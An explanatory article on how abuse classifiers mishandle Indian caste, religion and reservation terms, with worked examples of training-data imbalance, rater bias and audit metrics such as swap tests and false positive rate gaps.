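# Cultural bias in content moderation models: how abuse classifiers treat caste, religion and reservation terms

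## What are caste, religion and reservation terms, and what does an abuse classifier do with them?

An abuse classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to be abusive, toxic or hateful. Social media platforms use the scores to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. A classifier is culturally biased when it makes more mistakes on the language of some communities than others. In India, the problem mostly concerns the names of castes and religions, and the vocabulary of reservation, the country's system of quotas in public jobs, education and legislatures for listed disadvantaged groups.

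Two invented posts show the errors an abuse classifier can make with these terms. The first is "My grandmother was a Chamar from Agra and taught herself to read." Chamar is the name of a large caste whose traditional trade was leather, and the post is family history. If the classifier's training examples used "Chamar" mostly as an insult, it may produce a false positive, which means it flags a harmless text. The second post is "What would a quotawala know about surgery?" *Quotawala* means roughly "quota person", and the post implies that a doctor owes his job to his caste and does not deserve it. The classifier may pass this post, which contains no swear word and names no caste. Passing an abusive text is called a false negative.

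### Caste and its official categories

Caste is a hereditary social ranking in South Asia. In *Caste-hate speech*, a report for the International Dalit Solidarity Network, Shanmugavelan (2021) traces the English word to the Portuguese *casta*, meaning race or lineage, and notes that it is used for two Indian words, *varna* and *jati*. *Varna* refers to the four broad classes of Hindu tradition, ranked from Brahmins (the priestly class) at the top through Kshatriyas and Vaishyas to Shudras. A *jati* is the specific group a person is born into, often associated with a traditional occupation. People have mostly married within their jati. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste in matchmaking by language models, describes caste as organising social life through this practice, hereditary status and occupational rank.

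There are thousands of castes, and *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022) points out that no authoritative source codifies them. Anyone who wants to check a classifier against "all caste names" therefore has no list to start from. Bhatt and colleagues used a few frequent terms (the four varnas, Dalit, SC/ST and OBC) and warned that these are broad, overlapping categories, not caste names.

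The groups that other Hindus treated as "untouchable" are outside the four varnas. Many of their members now call themselves Dalit, a word that originally meant broken or crushed and has become a name of political assertion. Bahujan, "the majority of the people", is a broader political name that usually includes Dalits, lower castes and Adivasis, the indigenous tribes. *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan et al., 2021) puts the number of people in caste-oppressed groups in India at 300 million or more. Caste also extends beyond Hinduism, and the paper's interviewees included a Dalit Christian, a Dalit Muslim and a Dalit Sikh.

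The groups with most of the status and power are called dominant castes, upper castes or Savarna, which means "within the varnas". Brahmins and Rajputs are the usual examples. "Dominant" describes power and has no fixed legal meaning. For example, Shanmugavelan cites Jat pride as dominant-caste boasting, but Rajasthan lists Jats among its backward classes.

India's president specifies which castes and tribes count as Scheduled Castes (SC) and Scheduled Tribes (ST) in each state, under Articles 341 and 342 of the constitution, according to the Census of India's *Scheduled Castes & Scheduled Tribes*. Each list is valid only in its own state, so a family can lose the status by moving to another state. The tribal list alone has more than 700 entries, according to the Ministry of Tribal Affairs' *Funds for Welfare of Tribal Communities* (2024). Most SCs are people whom others would call Dalit,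 but Dalit is a name that people adopt for themselves rather than a legal status. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are castes that the state regards as socially and educationally disadvantaged but that were mostly not "untouchable".

People do not qualify as SC, ST or OBC through poverty alone. When petitioners asked the Supreme Court for income-based priority within the quotas, the government replied that reservation for these groups rests on historic factors and social backwardness, as LiveLaw reported in *'Reservation Not Only Based On Economic Status'* (2026). However, better-off OBC members, called the "creamy layer", cannot use the quota. The government opposed extending that exclusion to SCs and STs, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt opposes plea in Supreme Court on income-based quota* (2026).

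### Reservation in numbers

When India's central government fills posts by nationwide open competition, it reserves 15% for SCs, 7.5% for STs and 27% for OBCs. A further 10% goes to Economically Weaker Sections (EWS), poorer people whom the other three quotas do not cover. These figures come from a reply to parliament by the Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions, *Vacancies in Government Departments* (2024), and The Wire found the same four in the ministry's annual report for 2024–25. The four quotas total 59.5% of posts. The remaining 40.5% are open to everyone, and people outside all these groups are commonly called "general category".

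The three older central quotas add up to 49.5%. Indian courts allow governments to exceed 50% only in extraordinary circumstances. States set their own figures, and in October 2026 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh applied the 50% ceiling there. It held that OBCs were entitled to 14% of state posts and refused an increase to 27%, according to Webindia123's *OBCs entitled to 14% reservation, not 27%, in public services* (2026). Quotas also cover central universities and some seats in parliament, but no law extends them to private colleges, as a parliamentary committee noted in PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

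People argue about caste, religion and reservation constantly, much of it online. In August 2026, a social media movement called Reservation Hatao Andolan, roughly the "Remove Reservation Movement", held a protest in Delhi. One YouTuber's demands there included a government white paper on the reservation system's effects over 80 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Quota within quota, more EWS benefits* (2026). A moderation system in India will encounter the words "quota" and "SC" in many ordinary political posts, some quite hostile to the quotas.

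### How the words can mislead a machine

Even the names of official categories can cause problems for a classifier. "SC" stands for Scheduled Castes, but it is also the usual newspaper abbreviation for the Supreme Court, and the summary of the Hindustan Times story on the creamy layer uses it both ways in one sentence. "Other Backward Classes" contains the word "backward", which is rude almost everywhere outside Indian law. Researchers would need to test whether the word raises classifier scores in this phrase, and they have tested very few reservation terms.

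A classifier can wrongly flag people who describe themselves with self-chosen names such as Dalit and Bahujan. Other people distort these names to disguise insults. Kain and colleagues reproduce a tweet that spells Dalit as "Dull-it", and suggest that automated filters may not recognise the word in that form. They also record "Bhimte", a twist on *Jai Bhim*, the greeting with which many Dalits honour B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who drafted India's constitution. A model that recognises only the standard spelling can flag harmless uses of "Dalit" and still miss "Dull-it".

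Some caste names are also used as insults. Shanmugavelan describes "Bhangi" as a caste name that people in Pakistan use as a slur for sanitation workers of the Chura caste. "Chamar" has a similar history in Hindi. Kain and colleagues cite a proverb that expresses mock surprise that a Chamar has given his daughter an "upper-caste" name, Rajrani. Only the proverb's contempt is offensive, and the only word a filter could catch is the community's name. A platform that blocks that word stops the proverb but also prevents Chamars from identifying themselves by caste.

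Harmless words can also become caste insults. One of their interviewees said that people in Rajasthan taunt members of the Mali caste with the local word for onion. Another said that people turn "Pasmanda", a name for a movement of Dalit Muslims, into "Pasanda", a meat dish. A moderator from outside the region would probably miss both insults, and a classifier would be even more likely to miss them.

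A surname can indicate caste even when the sentence contains no caste word. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), a language model correctly classified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste names in a set of land records from Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh are well-known markers. The model was less reliable on the names of village council heads in Rajasthan, which lack consistent markers. This fits Dasanaike's expectation, in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), that accuracy depends on how distinctive a name is to its group. The researcher asked the model for the caste outright, so the finding does not prove that an abuse classifier reacts to surnames. But it does mean that removing the caste words from a post may still leave the caste clear, both to a model and to someone who wants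 to humiliate the person named.

The main religious names (Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist, Jain) are far fewer and much better known, and most of them appear in the training data of general-purpose classifiers. But the social position of the groups they name differs between countries. Christians are a majority in most Western countries but, according to Bhatt and colleagues, make up 2.3% of India's population, so Western assumptions about which group is vulnerable do not apply in India.

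Policy words are probably the hardest for a classifier. "Quota", "merit" and "general category" don't name anyone, and people use them every day in civil arguments, but they can also be used as insults. Drawing on earlier research, *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) describes how members of privileged castes often present themselves as casteless and meritorious while lower-caste people stay marked by caste. A remark that a hospital should hire "on merit" may therefore be a view about recruitment, or it may be aimed at a Dalit surgeon who works there.

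Even trained readers have trouble with these terms. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of social media comments labelled for aggression and bias, counts a comment as casteist or classist if it discriminates against a person on the basis of caste or class. One example is a Hindi complaint that the top ten or twenty ministers in the central cabinet are, with one or two exceptions, all "15 percent" people. The dataset's English translation refers to people with 15% reservation, which would make Scheduled Castes the target. But the Hindi contains no word for reservation, and in Bahujan politics "the 15 percent" is a familiar name for the upper castes, as opposed to the other 85 percent. That reading better fits a complaint about who runs the cabinet. If it is correct, the comment attacks the upper castes, and a classifier trained on the English translation would wrongly learn to treat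 it as an attack on Scheduled Castes.

### One word, several uses

"Chamar" is a legal category on a state's list of Scheduled Castes. In the post about the grandmother it is a self-description, and in a stranger's reply to that post it may be a slur. If the granddaughter then writes "he called me a Chamar in front of the whole office", she is using the word to report abuse. These uses differ in who is speaking, to whom and for what purpose, and a classifier that receives only the text of a single post often has little of this information.

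Indian legislators faced the same difficulty and made the offence depend on purpose and audience rather than on a list of forbidden words. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 makes it an offence to abuse a member of these groups by caste name "within public view" when the purpose is to humiliate, as Kain and colleagues set out. A court can hear witnesses about purpose and audience, but an automated filter has to estimate both from the wording.

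Even recent language models, which take the surrounding sentence into account, are known to mistake reports of abuse for abuse. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gave the model MiniMax 173 test items that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and MiniMax misclassified 27. In its generated explanations, MiniMax identified the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the post. In the same study, another model, GLM, produced 13 false positives on statements about Black people, 8 of which involved reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group have taken over for their own use. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that its detection system flagged quotations, including news headlines, and that adding an explicit instruction not to flag them seemed to fix the problem. None of these results concerns caste, but a Dalit journalist who quotes a casteist threat is writing the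 same kind of sentence that these systems misclassified.

### From text to score to action

An abuse classifier breaks a post into words or fragments of words, converts them to numbers, and combines the numbers into a single score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any post that scores above it. The platform then decides what to do with flagged posts. It might, for instance, remove posts above 0.95 automatically and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human. At best, the score estimates how likely the people who labelled the training examples would have been to call the post abusive, rather than how much harm the post does.

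Two rates summarise the errors at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags:

false positive rate = harmless posts flagged ÷ all harmless posts

The false negative rate is the share of abusive posts that it passes:

false negative rate = abusive posts passed ÷ all abusive posts

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tested two existing classifiers on example sentences that had all been labelled harmless, so every flag was a false positive. With the threshold at 0.5, a filter used in preparing training data for language models flagged 7.81% of the sentences, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%, about four times as many. Reclaimed slurs were among the highest-scoring terms, along with some other community words. Comparable figures for caste terms are scarce.

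When operators raise the threshold, the classifier flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abusive ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the threshold helps only if the classifier generally scores abusive posts higher than harmless ones. Suppose it gives the sentence about the Chamar grandmother 0.62 and the sneer at the quotawala surgeon 0.18 (invented scores). No threshold gets both right, because the harmless post scores higher than the abusive one. A threshold of 0.5 gets both wrong. Raising it to 0.7 clears the sentence about the grandmother but still misses the sneer, along with any real abuse that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering it below 0.18 catches the sneer but flags the sentence about the grandmother and a great many other harmless posts.

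## Why would a classifier flag a community's name, or miss a casteist insult?

To train an abuse classifier, developers collect comments, pay people to label each one as abusive or harmless, and adjust a model until its scores match the labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) gives three possible reasons why a classifier would treat a group's name as toxic: the mix of people who wrote the comments, the prejudices of the people who labelled them, and the way the developers chose which comments to label. Two more causes matter for caste. Most current classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of web text, and labellers can record only the harms that their label scheme includes.

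### When a name arrives mostly with abuse

Harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, according to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). A team that labelled tweets at random would have to read more than 30, on average, to find one. Developers therefore usually search for words and topics that attract abuse, or for words and user names taken from abusive posts they already have. This saves money, but some groups' names then enter the data mainly through abusive posts. A search for casteist slurs will return many posts that insult Chamars and few in which Chamars discuss exams or weddings.

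The effect is easiest to see in naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. "Dalit" occurs in 200 comments, 120 abusive and 80 harmless. (All these figures are invented.) The classifier starts from the overall rate of abuse, expressed as odds:

starting odds = 10,000 abusive ÷ 90,000 harmless = 0.11, a probability of 0.10

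It then compares how common the word is in abusive and harmless comments:

share of abusive comments with "Dalit" = 120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%

share of harmless comments with "Dalit" = 80 ÷ 90,000 = 0.089%

ratio = 13.5

Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability:

new odds = 0.11 × 13.5 = 1.5

probability = 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 0.60

Programmers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is about 2.6, so "Dalit" adds 2.6 to the log-odds and moves them from −2.2 to about 0.4. The same 200 comments would have the same effect in a training set of any size, as long as a tenth of all comments were abusive.

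The sentence "My sister is a Dalit lawyer" scores 0.60 if its other words are equally common in abusive and harmless comments. Without "Dalit" it would score 0.10, so at a threshold of 0.5 the name alone gets it flagged. If "caste" is three times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones, a neutral sentence with both "Dalit" and "caste" has odds of 4.5 and scores 0.82. Naive Bayes counts the two words as independent evidence even though people often use them together.

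The arithmetic is right for this training set, where 60% of the comments with "Dalit" are abusive, but the classifier applies that average to every sentence that contains the word. To cancel the effect, the developers would need to add about 1,000 harmless comments that mention Dalits, which would lower the abusive share of comments with the word to 10%.

Naive Bayes is too crude for real moderation. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019), it caught only about 5% of the toxic comments from a news discussion platform. Neural networks can use context, so in principle they can learn to distinguish "I am Dalit" from "Dalits are filthy", but they need enough harmless examples to do so. If nearly every training comment containing the word is abusive, a network that relies on the word alone makes few mistakes, so training does little to teach it to use context.

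### How researchers found the problem

The best-known demonstration is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. They trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

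The team then drew up a list of 51 identity terms and checked how often such words appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. Some were heavily over-represented in the toxic ones, and others were not:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
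| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |

In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same rate, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (6 × 9.6%), which is close to the invented 60% for "Dalit".

To test whether the skewed counts caused the model's bias, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to correct the imbalance for particular identity terms, and retrained the network. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 passages chosen at random. They trained each version ten times and measured how far the false positive rate for each term differed from the overall rate. The sum of these differences was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 with the random passages and 52.94 with the chosen ones. So the imbalance caused much of the bias, but not all of it. The team also had to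 match the length of the added passages, because short comments were more often toxic. This probably matters for sentences like "I am Dalit", which are as short as many insults.

Reichert and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 400,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform. Among comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. The classifiers they trained on this data had false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity.

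Neither study tested caste. Dixon and colleagues' charts include the terms Sikh, Muslim, Buddhist and Indian, but not Hindu or any caste name. The mechanism should work the same way for "Dalit" wherever the training data has the same imbalance. A developer could check a particular dataset for that imbalance in minutes by counting.

### Insults that the classifier never learned

The same arithmetic can make the classifier miss a casteist insult. If a slur never occurs in the training comments, naive Bayes has no ratio for it and ignores it. Adding the slur to a neutral sentence leaves the score at 0.10.

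Real systems can behave similarly. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) tested Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, on the same exclamation with an English obscenity and with its Hindi equivalent in Roman letters. The English version scored 0.97 and the Hindi one 0.10. The sentence "You are a person" scored about the same as the Hindi version, so the Hindi word apparently added nothing to the score. That word is a common swear word, and casteist insults used in only one district are likely to be much rarer in training data.

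Neural models split unfamiliar words into fragments, and each fragment carries associations from other words that contain it. "Quotawala" might become "quota" and "wala", both harmless, and "Dull-it" might become "dull" and "it". The resulting signal has little to do with the insult.

Differences in script and spelling make casteist insults harder to detect. Hindi and Tamil have their own scripts, and the training data for an English-only classifier contains little or no text in either. Many Indians also type Hindi in Roman letters, with no agreed spelling, so one slur can appear as "chamar", "chamaar" or "chmar". If a training set contains a slur 60 times in six spellings, it may include only ten examples of each, and none of a seventh.

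A classifier can also miss an insult when its training data mostly uses the word in another sense. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, list "pariah" and "dhobi" among the everyday slurs reported to be rampant online in India. English took "pariah" from the name of a Tamil caste, the Paraiyar, and English-language newspapers now use it for isolated governments. A model trained on that usage has many examples of the word, but few in which it attacks a caste. "Dhobi" is the name of a caste of washermen and also the ordinary Hindi word for someone who does laundry.

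An innocent name can also look like an obscenity. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a 2020 news story about a woman from Assam whose online job application was rejected because of her surname, Chutia. Chutia is the name of her community, but in Roman letters it looks almost the same as a very common Hindi insult. More Hindi training data would help a classifier catch the insult, but might well also make it more likely to flag her name.

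### Who decides what is abusive

A comment counts as abusive in the training data if the raters thought it was. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) studied how much such judgements depend on where raters live. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments, drawing 4,554 from datasets that Jigsaw had already labelled. Half the comments were likely to cause disagreement, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own judgement.

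Raters in India gave some of the highest offensiveness ratings. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same raters, reports average ratings above 1.2 in India, Egypt, Brazil and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. Giving raters a definition narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them. A classifier trained on the Indian ratings would therefore probably flag more of these comments than one trained on the Chinese ratings.

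Indians don't necessarily share one view of what is offensive. The study grouped India with Singapore in a region of 554 raters, and compared how much raters agreed with others in their region and with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means they agreed equally with both. The ratio was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, but only 1.04 for India and Singapore, which was not significantly different from chance. The grouping may partly explain this, since Singapore's raters must have given lower scores than India's to produce the joint average. But the companion paper found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in all the ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Hiring Indian raters therefore doesn't settle what Indians find offensive, because the ratings also depend on which Indians are hired.

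Caste may be one of the things that divide raters, but Davani and colleagues did not analyse it because they studied only categories that people recognise in every region. They also accepted only people who reported reading and writing English very well. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, about 10% of Indians understand English, and that minority is unlikely to be a fair sample of castes. Ghosh and colleagues warned that the Indian raters in their own study might over-represent the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs.

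The evidence that caste would affect the labels is therefore indirect. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites a finding that Black raters were more likely than white raters to call anti-Black posts offensive. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that the rater's identity and the target's identity interact, so the same group of raters can be sensitive to hatred of one group and underestimate hatred of another. The most suggestive result for caste is in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), which found that inexperienced raters were more sensitive to hate speech, and disagreed less about it, when it targeted groups that people stereotype as competent. The usual insult to people who benefit from reservation is that they are incompetent. If the result applies to caste, raters who share that stereotype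 would be less likely to label the remark about the quotawala surgeon as abuse.

Majority voting then removes much of the knowledge that a few raters have. Suppose one rater in ten recognises "quotawala" as a casteist sneer, and three raters chosen at random label each comment. The chance that at least two of them recognise it is 2.8%, so the dataset would record the sneer as harmless about 97 times in 100. A classifier trained on that dataset would learn to treat it as harmless too.

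*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* suggests that developers can get round this by writing a codebook precise enough for raters from any background to apply. This would help with insults the developers know about, but the Rajasthani onion taunt would be included only if someone who had heard it helped write the codebook.

### What the language model already associates with caste

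When developers train a language model further on labelled comments, any associations it learned earlier can affect the scores. Several studies have found caste associations in such models. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models with pairs of nearly identical sentences about identity groups in Goa, where a score of 50% means no preference for the stereotyped version. In English, all five scored above 50% on caste, from 53.5% to 67.3%, and three results were statistically significant. In Konkani, Goa's main language, one model scored 51.5% and two others about 44%. *AmchiBias* suggests this is because Konkani speakers use their own caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which were less common in the models' training data. If so, the lower scores reflect how little the models learned about caste in Konkani compared with English, which would also make them worse at recognising a casteist insult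 in Konkani.

Larger models have such associations too. *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, had a stereotyping rate of 79.52% on caste and 70.49% on religion. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that the later GPT-4o favoured Brahmins and Kayasthas over Dalit and lower-caste groups. In one of the study's examples, a model filled a blank with "Dalit" in a sentence about riding a horse in a ritual, which the researchers took as a sign that the model treats the act as a provocation. News reports could produce this association without hostile intent, since a Dalit bridegroom on a horse usually makes the news because somebody has attacked him.

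These tests measure stereotypes, and a model could have learned a stereotype about Dalits without scoring harmless sentences about them as abusive. The link to abuse scores is better established for other words. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted every training comment that contained certain biased terms and retrained their classifier, it was still biased against those terms, probably because of the pretrained model it was built on.

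### Harms that have no label

Raters can only choose from the labels they are given. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024) reviewed 492 datasets of hateful communication and found that 38% covered race, 35% gender and 32% religion, while targets such as class, disability and age were rare. Some label schemes do include caste, such as a dataset definition recorded in *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), which lists it alongside race, ethnicity and national origin, and three of the five Indian datasets listed in *HateDay* (2024).

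Even an Indian research team's dataset can lack a caste label if the team starts from Western data. For *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay relabelled 5,409 comments from a Jigsaw dataset. They used five categories of bias: gender, religion, race, politics and LGBTQ. They left out others because the original comments contained too few examples. That was sensible for that dataset, but a classifier trained on it has no category for casteist comments, and checking its accuracy category by category will not reveal the gap.

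The definition of abuse can exclude casteism in a less obvious way. Jigsaw's raters looked for comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A rater who judges by tone could reasonably decide that the remark about the quotawala surgeon isn't abusive. An angry reply from a Dalit that included swearing would fit the definition much better.

Labelling rules can also lead a classifier to flag people who report abuse. Sahoo and colleagues considered quoting a biased statement just as harmful as making one, so they told raters to mark a comment as biased even when it only quoted someone else. Under this rule, flagging a Dalit journalist for quoting a casteist threat counts as correct.

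A caste label lets raters record casteist comments and also prompts them to collect harmless ones that mention caste. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* has a "non-casteist" label, and one of its examples is a Bengali comment whose writer asks why people talk of Brahmins and Namashudras (a Dalit caste of Bengal) when all Hindus are one. Examples like this teach a classifier that a caste name can appear in a harmless post. Labeling this comment "non-casteist" is debatable, though, because some Dalits would regard the appeal to Hindu unity as a way of telling them to stop talking about caste.

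### Do Western ideas of fairness carry over to India?

Sambasivan and colleagues offer a broader explanation for these gaps. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, most of them based in India and all with experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and studied how companies and the state were using AI there. They argue that research on algorithmic fairness took its groups, measures and ideas of justice from the West, particularly the United States, and that these do not fit India. The research concentrates on race and gender and neglects Dalits and Adivasis. Its datasets rely on everyone leaving a digital trace, but half of India's population, mostly women, rural people and Adivasis, had no internet access. Its standard tests come from American law, while India has its own approach to justice in reservation. The engineers, including the Indian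 ones, mostly come from privileged castes and have little contact with the people their systems affect.

The paper includes no test of an abuse classifier. Much of its evidence concerns facial recognition, lending and welfare, so each part of the argument needs checking separately.

Caste is missing from the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues charted, from Sahoo and colleagues' categories and from the D3CODE analysis. Unequal internet access may also skew what a classifier learns. People who are offline write no posts, but others still write about them, so a classifier may learn the word "Adivasi" almost entirely from outsiders and miss the ordinary ways Adivasis use it themselves.

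The argument is weaker if it means that classifiers simply reproduce American opinions. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from each region and found that they matched those from Latin America and the Arab countries best, and those from Oceania and East Asia worst. The researchers were concerned about how poorly the scores matched North American opinion. They suggest that the pattern arises because many of the crowdworkers who label data live in poorer countries. So the comments and categories may be Western even when many of the raters are not.

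Ideas of justice are harder to transfer between Indian law and content moderation. Reservation divides a limited number of jobs and seats, but a moderation system can approve any number of posts, so it has nothing to divide into quotas. But Indian law does raise a problem for the usual fairness test, which requires equal error rates across groups. The Atrocities Act protects Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes and gives other castes no equivalent protection. An operator who followed the same principle would treat a missed insult to a Dalit as worse than a missed insult to a Brahmin, while the usual test counts the two errors equally.

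The technical methods carry over to India fairly well. A classifier can learn to treat "Dalit" as a sign of abuse in the same way it can with "gay". Sambasivan and colleagues recommend existing techniques as a starting point for India, such as changing one word in a sentence and checking how the score changes. They warn that applying these techniques there takes extra work. For example, India has no public dataset comparable to the census data that American researchers can use for lists of names.

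They argue that adapting a model to India can be "window dressing" while its developers remain so distant from the communities it affects. For abuse classifiers, this seems at least partly right. After a developer adds "Dull-it" to the training data, people who want to insult Dalits can invent another spelling. Those who receive the insults are the most likely to notice, and a developer who has no contact with them will find out late, if at all.

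## How can an auditor measure whether groups are treated differently?

Anyone who can send text to an abuse classifier and read its scores can test it, even without its training data or code. Auditors can swap one group's name for another in a sentence, count errors on real posts, compare how the classifier ranks posts, or run a prepared suite of test sentences. These methods measure different things, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

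### Swapping one group's name for another

A swap test might start from the sentence "My neighbour is a Brahmin". The auditor replaces "Brahmin" with "Dalit", leaves the other words alone and compares the two scores. If the score rises from 0.15 to 0.40, the new word must have caused the rise, because nothing else changed. Repeating this with many sentences gives the mean score shift:

mean score shift = average of (score with the new term − score with the original term)

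In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced pronouns such as "he" or "she" in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and measured the change in toxicity score. They used 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

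These shifts look small, but a small average shift can still push some posts over the threshold. Suppose ten harmless posts mention Brahmins, and the auditor changes the word to "Dalits". One classifier raises all ten scores from 0.10 to 0.15. Another leaves nine scores unchanged and raises the tenth from 0.30 to 0.80. The mean shift is 0.05 in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.5 only the second classifier flags an extra post. For a similar reason, when Ghosh and colleagues searched for unknown biased terms, they recorded the shifts separately for 33 template sentences with a range of starting scores instead of averaging them.

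Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared the comments that the classifier flagged before and after each swap:

label distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times ÷ comments flagged at least once)

If the classifier flags 100 comments before the swap and 110 after it, and 95 comments are flagged both times, it has flagged 115 different comments in total. The label distance is 1 − 95 ÷ 115, or 0.17. In the study, the distance was between about 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Swapping the names therefore changed many decisions, even though it moved the average score by only a few hundredths.

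A swap test assumes that both versions of a sentence deserve the same score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this is not always true, since comparing a man to Hitler means something very different from comparing him to Gandhi. The assumption often fails for caste, because castes are not interchangeable. "The priests kept Dalits out of the temple" describes a familiar form of discrimination. Replacing "Dalits" with "Brahmins" makes the sentence bizarre, because the priests would usually be Brahmins themselves. "He got in through the SC quota" has no Brahmin version. "You Chamar!" is much more likely to be an insult than "You Brahmin!", so a good classifier should score the two differently.

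An auditor therefore needs people who know the castes concerned to read every pair and discard those whose meaning has changed. The remaining pairs will mostly be bland sentences like the one about the neighbour. They can show that a classifier reacts to the word "Dalit", but they reveal little about how it handles an argument about caste.

### Counting errors on real posts

To find out how often a classifier wrongly flags what people actually write, an auditor collects real posts that name each group and asks raters to label them as harmless or abusive. The auditor then compares the false positive rates:

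false positive rate gap = false positive rate for posts naming group A − false positive rate for posts naming group B

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 harmless posts that name Dalits and a separate 1,000 that name Brahmins. The classifier flags 120 of the posts about Dalits and 40 of the posts about Brahmins. (These figures are invented.)

false positive rate for Dalits = 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%

false positive rate for Brahmins = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

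gap = 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points

A different sample of posts would give a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 points

95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 1.2, or about 5.6 to 10.4 points

The interval is well above zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. If the percentages were the same but each group had only 100 posts, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the interval would run from 0.6 to 15.4, so the auditor could say little about the size of the gap. Auditors will often have this problem with small jatis, because few people post about them.

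A gap in scores between groups can have more than one cause. Posts about Dalits may describe violence or quote threats more often than posts about Brahmins, and the classifier may be reacting to those words instead of the caste name. The auditor can test this by swapping the caste names in the same posts, wherever the swap makes sense. If the scores barely change, the other words are probably responsible. That result would help a developer decide what to fix, but people who write about atrocities would still have their posts removed.

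The same calculation works for false negatives if the auditor uses abusive posts and counts those the classifier misses. The results are harder to compare between groups because people insult Dalits and Brahmins in different ways. A higher miss rate for one group may mean that abuse against it uses more coded language. Auditors should still measure both false positives and false negatives, since a classifier can do worse on both for the same group.

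All these figures depend on the labels. Suppose the raters share the classifier's bias and wrongly label as abusive 80 of the 120 harmless posts about Dalits that it flagged. Those 80 posts drop out of the harmless set, and the audit counts their flags as correct. The classifier then appears to have flagged 40 of 920 harmless posts, or 4.3%. The rate for Brahmins is 4%, so the gap almost disappears even though the classifier has not changed.

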